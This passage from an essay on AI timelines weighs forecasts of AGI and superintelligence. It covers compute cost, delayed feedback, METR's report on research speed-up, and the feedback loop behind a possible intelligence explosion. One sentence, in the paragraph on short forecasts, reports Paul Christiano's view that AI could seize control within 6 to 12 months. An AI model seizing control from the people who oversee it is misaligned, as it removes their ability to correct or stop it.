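The 16% step also concerns computation, but its argument is different from the combinatorial one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. Current models already cost far less than people for the software tasks they can do, which weakens this step, although the remaining tasks may need much larger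 models.

Their concern about learning speed still matters, but the problem is delayed feedback rather than combinatorial cost. People learn many skills over years from feedback that arrives in sequence, and AI can't learn them faster without good simulations or a way to learn in parallel.

Naam's earlier argument from non-linear difficulty was close to the combinatorial claim, but in November he relied mainly on the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and its performance at work inside companies. That evidence is stronger because it comes from AI agents at work rather than from an analogy with chemistry.

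Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the AI Futures forecast for other reasons. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and does not address whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else. That could require data from other fields, or better ways to train on tasks without clear answers. Tadepalli also thinks the estimated speed-up of Anthropic's researchers is too high. If AI made them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Answers to a similar question at OpenAI imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, though OpenAI's staff may benefit less than Anthropic's.

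Other sceptics expect AGI to take much longer because today's models need far more examples than people do and handle novelty badly. This objection is the closest to the combinatorial argument. If a model needed separate examples for every new combination of circumstances, no supply of data would be enough. The tests of compositional generalisation suggest that models need fewer examples than that, but they don't show how many each kind of work requires.

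At the other end of the range, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could seize control within 6 to 12 months. The disagreement between the short and long forecasts is mainly about how far and how soon success in AI research will spread to other work, and has little to do with the number of possible cases.

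### From AGI to ASI

ASI requires a separate forecast because it has to outperform large organisations, and compute requirements may scale differently beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 10-billion-fold in a decade. Over that decade, capability would rise by ten steps if each tenfold increase added a fixed step, or 10-billion-fold if capability were proportional to effective compute. The combinatorial argument predicts the linear case, but ASI could still arrive soon if only a few steps separate it from AGI.

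Human organisations complete projects that take 10,000 people ten years, by dividing the work and checking the parts. This is a reason to doubt that cost must grow exponentially with a project's size. Such a project takes 200 million hours, 100,000 times as much work as a 2,000-hour task. If supply grows tenfold a year, the wait between the two is five years if cost is proportional to size, ten years if it grows as the square of size, and more than two million years if it doubles with every added 27 hours. A large group of AGIs could presumably divide and check work as human organisations do, though coordinating them would take extra resources.

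Such a group may become affordable fairly quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, even if investment stopped growing. At a fourfold yearly decline, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That would make it cheaper to run many existing systems together, but it doesn't show that a group of them would have better judgment than one.

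Growth could also be faster than exponential if AI improves AI. Suppose the first tenfold gain takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Any number of gains would take less than two years in total. Genewein and colleagues call growth of this general kind hyperbolic, and note that in finite systems it normally slows long before it becomes infinite.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions people may draw from Anthropic's acceleration. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He considers METR's report strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

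In his reasoning, better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Whether the gains grow or shrink depends on the strength of every link in this loop. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% gain in capability adds 2% to research labour, each extra 1% of labour adds 0.5% to research effort, and each extra 1% of effort adds 0.8% to capability. The first gain then leads to a second of 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%, and later gains keep shrinking. If each extra 1% of labour added 0.7% to effort instead, the second gain would be 1.12% and later gains would keep growing.

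Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. He thinks the link from labour to effort is only slightly stronger, because researchers may still run short of compute for experiments. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this bottleneck but does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. He also thinks the link from effort to better AI is a bit stronger, since some of the faster progress in late 2025 apparently came from easier gains.

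If combinatorial cost matters for ASI, it should weaken this last link, because each improvement would take much more research than the one before. Cotra calculates that naively compounding the present acceleration would produce superintelligence within a year. This calculation assumes that improvements will not become so hard to find, or experiments so scarce, that they cancel out the extra labour. Davidson thinks this assumption could prove true or false. An earlier version of Davidson's post estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion. At that pace, the ten steps of the linear case would take three to five years instead of ten.
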